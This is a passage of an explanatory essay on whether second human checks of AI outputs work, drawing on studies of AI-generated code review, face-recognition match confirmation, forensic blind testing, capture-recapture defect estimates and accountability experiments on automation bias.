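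Even if the person who wrote the prompt does read the code, the check may not be independent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and the humans involved often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent towards a solution already believes in the approach, much as an officer who ran a face search may already have a suspect in mind.

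The second approver may also be a program. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The announcement doesn't mention whether Copilot may approve code that Copilot wrote. If it may, the author and the reviewer could be the same model, with the same blind spots. A program couldn't be the second checker under the EU's rule for face matches, which requires two human beings.

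Human reviewers increasingly use AI too. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review. In about 62 percent of randomly chosen pairs of these developers, both would be in that group. Both could then miss a problem that an AI summary leaves out, even if they never spoke to each other. However, 89 percent said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid.

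### Twice as many reviews for each person

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

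The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

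Those percentages don't show how the numbers of reviews changed. The table combines them with the growth in volume, on the assumption that both cover the same months.

| | Early 2025, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

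This looks more like overload than loafing. As automated review spread, reviewers kept commenting on their usual number of pull requests and let the extra ones through with less attention. If they had started leaving the work to the AI reviewers, we would expect them to have commented on fewer. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a correct change needs no comment.

But three commented reviews a month is not a heavy load, so "overload" may be too generous an explanation. The company had set a target for writing code but not for reviewing it, and an engineer who spent an afternoon on a colleague's pull request had less time to meet that target.

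Reviewers don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the company's AI label drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that also found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. However, about 90 percent of the company's pull requests carried the AI label by the end, so the unlabelled ones may have been unusual.

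### Why a flat revert rate proves little

When a merged change causes problems, developers can revert it, or undo it with another pull request. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, so a manager might conclude that the thinner review did no harm.

Careful review is only one of the things that could produce this result. As a rough model,

share reverted = d × m × v,

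where d is the share of changes with a serious defect, m is the share of those defects that reviewers miss, and v is the share of missed defects that somebody later notices and removes by reverting. If d is 10 percent, m is 20 percent and v is 50 percent, developers revert 1 percent of changes. Now suppose reviewers miss 40 percent, but busy developers revert only 25 percent of what gets through and patch or overlook the rest. The revert rate is still 1 percent, though twice as many defects per 100 changes reach the program.

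The rate could also stay flat if the AI made fewer serious mistakes than people do, or if automated reviewers caught the mistakes that humans no longer looked for. In either case, the program would be as sound as before, but not because of the human reviewers.

He et al. are similarly cautious. They note that growth in pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts, and that changes labeled as AI-written may be safer to begin with. Counting reverts also misses many defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The team also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within two weeks of merging AI-written code. But they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files, so they treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

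The merge rate is no better as a measure of review, because an approval means less if reviewers have become more lenient. The rate also fell from 91 to 85 percent, though He and colleagues call it essentially stable. The share of pull requests left unmerged therefore rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reviewers may have rejected more of them, or developers may have abandoned more of their own.

### Loafing, overload and what nobody has separated

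Human review is more uneven in public projects than at this one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another human formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The rate was below 30 percent among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once.

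Some of that gap has more to do with the contributors than with AI. The gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The fleet operators' review rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, when the researchers found no traces of AI in anyone's pull requests.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI help closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted requests from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for purely human work. Overload alone doesn't explain this difference, because a tired reviewer should, if anything, save the remaining attention for less familiar contributors. Those contributors' changes may have been smaller, or polished AI-written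 code may have made the contributors look more competent than they were.

The court cases are the better evidence for loafing, because several lawyers said they had relied on someone else for a check that would have taken minutes. The software company is the better evidence for overload, or at least for managers setting aside too little time for reading. Neither rules out the other cause. Copeland was short of time as well as trusting, and a developer who approves a pull request without comment may be busy or may assume that the AI reviewer has read it.

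None of this research on code compares one human reviewer with two. He et al. counted whether anybody had reviewed a pull request, but their data don't show how much of it a reviewer read if they approved it without commenting. To separate the causes, researchers could plant errors in AI-written code, give every reviewer the same amount of time, and tell only some of them that a colleague will review it too. They could also tell some reviewers that the person who wrote the prompt has already read the code, and others that nobody has.

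## How can an organisation tell whether its second check works?

An employer could also test its own checkers with planted errors. Most employers already have the signatures and a record of how often the two checkers agreed, but these are little help in judging whether the check works.

Two checkers agree when both are right, but also when both follow the machine or the second copies the first. In the earlier example of 800 true and 200 false matches, agreement rises as the check gets worse:

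| | Cases on which the checkers agree | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 79% | 8 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 90% | 24 |
| Second checker copies the first | 100% | 40 |

A manager who rewards high agreement therefore rewards copying. To learn more, the manager has to know which answers were wrong.

### Planting false matches

Suppose a quality officer slips 100 false matches into the ordinary queue over several months. Two officers judge each match without seeing each other's answers. Each officer misses 20, including 12 that both miss.

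| | Second officer catches it | Second officer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First officer catches it | 72 | 8 |
| First officer misses it | 8 | 12 |

If their misses were independent, both officers would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. Rearranging the earlier correlation formula gives

r = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The second officer catches 8 of the first one's 20 misses, where an independent checker would catch 16. With so few misses, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. A system with 25,000 searches a month could easily include several hundred planted matches to get a more precise estimate. Detroit had 15 possible matches in 2024 and at that rate would need more than six years to produce 100 real ones, so a small force would have to pool its tests with others.

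The table also doesn't show whether the first officer has become less careful. The pair let 12 false matches through, but if the first officer would have missed only 12 when working alone, adding the second hasn't reduced the number missed. To find out, the force could randomly choose some officers to judge the same planted matches and tell them that nobody else will check. Skitka compared students with and without an automated aid in this way, using the same six events for both groups so that neither had events that were easier to spot.

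Changing what officers see can help to find out why they miss matches. If they miss fewer planted matches when the screen hides the colleague's answer, they have been copying it. If hiding the software's score helps, they have been relying on the score. If neither change helps, the likely causes are difficult faces, poor pictures or a lack of time.

Regularly planting errors may also keep officers alert, because people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. A force that stops planting them therefore can't assume its last results still hold. The quality officer knows the right answer immediately, and so can give officers the individual feedback that kept people from slackening in the Berlin experiments.

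A test should not lead to anyone's arrest, so the quality officer would have to use photographs of volunteers and withdraw each case as soon as both officers had answered.

### Keeping the test secret

Officers who recognise a planted match will probably look harder than usual. Crime laboratories have this problem with their routine tests, because analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research suggesting that analysts behave differently in such tests, which may inflate their accuracy. Scholars have also criticised the tests as too easy.

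The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, hides some of its tests among real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre's quality division prepares samples with known answers and submits them to six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how evidence normally reaches each section so that the test samples would arrive the same way. The paper reports that they submitted 973 samples from 2015 to 2018, of which analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests.

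Analysts recognised between 5 and 6 percent of the samples, though others may have guessed and said nothing. Recognition at this rate lowers the measured miss rate only slightly. An analyst who normally misses 20 percent of errors, but catches every error in the samples she recognises, would still have a measured miss rate of about 19 percent.

In Houston, case managers stand between the police and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, says blind testing requires such a buffer. Where detectives email stills directly to the examiner and phone to discuss the case, the tester would also need someone to play the detective. Houston ran its programme without a substantial budget increase, but the article warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find it hard to copy.

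The article also says that an American presidential science council advised that examiners in studies of forensic methods, and everyone they deal with, shouldn't know the right answers. The council also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the studies. By that standard, the head of a face recognition unit shouldn't plant its false matches.

### What only the second person found

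A unique catch is an error that the second person found and the first missed, as happened with eight of the 100 planted matches. An organisation can divide the second person's hours by the number of unique catches to find how many hours each one took.

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed matches, with a correlation of 0.5, the second officer compares the 760 pairs that the first has confirmed and stops 16 false ones. At five minutes a pair, this takes about 63 hours, or four hours for each false match stopped. If only 20 of the 1,000 matches were false, the second officer would stop one or two, with about 46 hours of checking for each one. The Dutch breast screening programme needed about 1,200 second readings to find each additional cancer.

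In ordinary casework, an employer can't count every overruled answer as a catch. In the earlier example, the second officer stopped more true matches than false ones. An overruled answer should count as a catch only after other evidence, or at least a third person, has shown that it was wrong.

Unique catches can also rise because the first checker has become careless. In the earlier example, the first checker went from catching 90 percent of errors to catching 80 percent, while the second caught half of the rest. With 100 errors, the second checker's unique catches would rise from five to ten, but so would the number of errors that both checkers missed. A manager who looked only at unique catches would conclude that the second checker had become twice as valuable.

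A second checker who catches no errors that the first missed may be working after an excellent colleague or may be approving everything. The quality officer could find out which by putting false matches into the second checker's queue with a colleague's "yes" already attached.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors show only how people handle the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real errors remain, an organisation can use capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then set the traps again. If many animals in the second catch carry marks, the population is probably small.

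Suppose two reviewers separately read the same AI-written report. One finds 18 errors, the other finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 18, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is

18 × 16 / 12 = 24.

Together they found 22, so about two remain.

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review that found inspections catch only 57 percent of defects on average.

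El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people, varying the inspectors' ability and how hard the defects were to find. The best of six estimators was Chapman's, which corrects a bias in small samples. For the report above it gives

(18 + 1) × (16 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 23.8.

Using it led to better decisions than the common policy of never reinspecting a document. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of respondents had never reinspected anything.

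Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. With the 100 planted matches, each officer caught 80 and both caught 72, so the first formula gives 80 × 80 / 72 ≈ 89. Together the officers found 88, so the estimate implies that they missed one false match, when they actually missed 12. The estimate would be furthest off where correlated errors had caused both officers to miss the most false matches.

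Software engineers have had the same difficulty. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that estimates were too low because real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable, partly because they also asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about another inspection, for which a rough number can be good enough.

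The estimate can also be too high. If two reviewers split a document between them without saying so, few errors will be on both lists, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

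Capture–recapture suits text and code, where one item can contain many errors. In face matching, an office could pool the false matches from a month's cases, but only if both officers judged every case. If the second officer sees only matches the first has confirmed, the two can never catch the same false match, so the formula fails.

El-Emam and Laitenberger also describe a controlled experiment that measured more directly what another reviewer adds. Porter and colleagues had one, two or four people inspect code. Two inspectors found a significantly larger share of the defects than one, while four did little better than two. This supports having a second person review code, though the experiment is from the 1990s and used human-written code.

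### Who has to answer for a missed error

An organisation that finds its second check inadequate may try to make the checkers more accountable. *Automation Bias*, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, tested this approach with professional pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance.

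Some pilots nevertheless said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation. When Mosier and colleagues went back over the data, they found that these pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check. But conscientious pilots may simply do both, in which case an employer can't create the habit by announcing that people are accountable. The pilots may also have arrived at the simulator feeling so much professional responsibility that the experimenters could hardly add to it.

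In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who didn't have to answer for anything. What people have to answer for may therefore matter, since a checker who has to explain backlogs rather than missed errors has a reason to hurry instead of looking closely.

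*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation, not counting the pilots. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students made more identification errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable.

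Wilkins then tested 40 people who played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently, but those who expected an interview didn't rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. So behaviour can change without the feeling that seemed to matter among the pilots. The game involved sharing resources rather than finding errors, so it is weak evidence about checkers.

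According to earlier research that Wilkins reviews, accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide. An office could announce that someone will pick a few cases each month and ask both checkers to explain them. It would have to keep doing so, because nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

### Reading the logs

To study the check, an employer needs a more detailed log than the AI Act requires, including which pictures each person opened and for how long, and whether the second person answered before seeing the first person's verdict.

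Such records are better at exposing a bad check than at confirming a good one. Nobody can compare two faces carefully in two seconds, and an officer who never opened the original still image can't have studied it. A longer time is weaker evidence that the check was careful, as the robot experiment showed. The order of decisions is more informative. It can show that the second officer is dropping doubts, if that officer often changes a "no" to a "yes" after seeing a colleague's answer but rarely does the reverse.

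Once staff know that a supervisor watches these numbers, they can produce good numbers without doing the checks. An officer can open both photographs, wait, and click "confirm" without comparing them. If the office requires at least 30 seconds per match, many checks will probably last just over 30 seconds.

Variation in checking time across cases is harder to fake. Someone who is comparing faces should usually take longer over a close lookalike than over two men with different noses, while someone who is just letting time pass will take about the same time over both. The office could look for this difference by planting matches of known difficulty.

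Short checks aren't always the checkers' fault. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinising them, and can make relying on the machine a rational choice. A supervisor who finds five-second checks should therefore look at the length of the queue before reprimanding anyone.

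### A checklist or an experiment

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that human oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods to range from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. An experimenter would record whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time noticed its errors and overrode them correctly.

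Langer and colleagues don't apply this to the two-person rule, but the difference is easy to illustrate:

| Question for a checklist | Question for an experiment |
|---|---|
| Do two named people confirm every match? | How many planted false matches do both confirm? |
| Have both completed a course? | How well does each tell apart lookalikes chosen by the office's own software? |
| Does the screen hide the first answer? | Do officers accept more false matches when a colleague's "yes" is visible? |
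| May either person block a match? | Does a junior officer block a false match that a sergeant has confirmed? |

An auditor can finish the checklist in an afternoon, but Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist can lead people to assume compliance without ensuring that the oversight is effective. The list could also grow indefinitely, for instance with rules on how long one person may monitor a system. Experiments provide evidence of effectiveness, but they require people trained in psychology or a related field, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. A face recognition office would have reason to repeat them after a change of staff or after a software update, because the new version may select different lookalikes.

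Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This seems too lenient for two-person checks, because two people who click "confirm" by reflex can produce a clear checklist result, and the organisation would then never run the experiment. A small test with planted errors at regular intervals would be safer.

Face matching is also one of the easier kinds of oversight to test, because the tester can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. Fairness is harder to test because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy together. Langer and colleagues fear that, without concrete standards, organisations could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best possible. A police force would find this harder to do if it had to report how many planted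 false matches both officers missed.

### Other uses for the same hours

A second check can work and still be a poor use of time. Deployers bound by the EU's rule must still use a second person, but an exempt police force or a law firm can replace that person with something else.

In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, the second officer spent 63 hours and reduced the false matches passed from 40 to 24, but increased the true matches rejected from 80 to 116. The table shows what three alternatives would have to achieve to stop about as many false matches. These are break-even figures, not measurements.

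| Alternative | What it would have to achieve | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One officer or specialist takes almost nine minutes per match instead of five | Wrong confirmations fall from 20 to 12 percent | 80 |
| A higher threshold removes half the false matches and 5 percent of the true ones before anyone looks | The officer wrongly confirms no more than 24 percent of the remaining false matches | 116 |
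| Officers spend half an hour each on finding better pictures for 127 matches | One better picture in eight prevents a wrong confirmation | 80 or fewer |

Giving all the hours to one expert, the first option, isn't obviously right, because in Balsdon and colleagues' experiment, adding people helped more than choosing better ones. It would be the best use of the hours if the extra time made one person that much more accurate.

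The higher threshold requires the least checking time of the options because it removes 140 comparisons. But the remaining false matches would be the closest lookalikes, so the officer might well confirm more than 24 percent of them.

When no better picture is available, an office can refuse to search. Houston's fingerprint examiners first decide whether a print is good enough to search, according to CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre. If a face recognition unit rejected unusable stills in the same way, its officers would not have to check lists of wrong matches.

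The planted matches can help an office choose between finding better pictures, bringing in a specialist and keeping the second officer. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) examined the quality of 376 planted fingerprints in Houston as well as the examiners' conclusions. A police force could rate its planted stills in the same way. If both officers miss mostly the blurred ones, the force should spend the hours on finding better pictures. If they both miss sharp photographs of close lookalikes, a specialist may help more. If most misses are by one officer alone, the second officer is probably worth the time.
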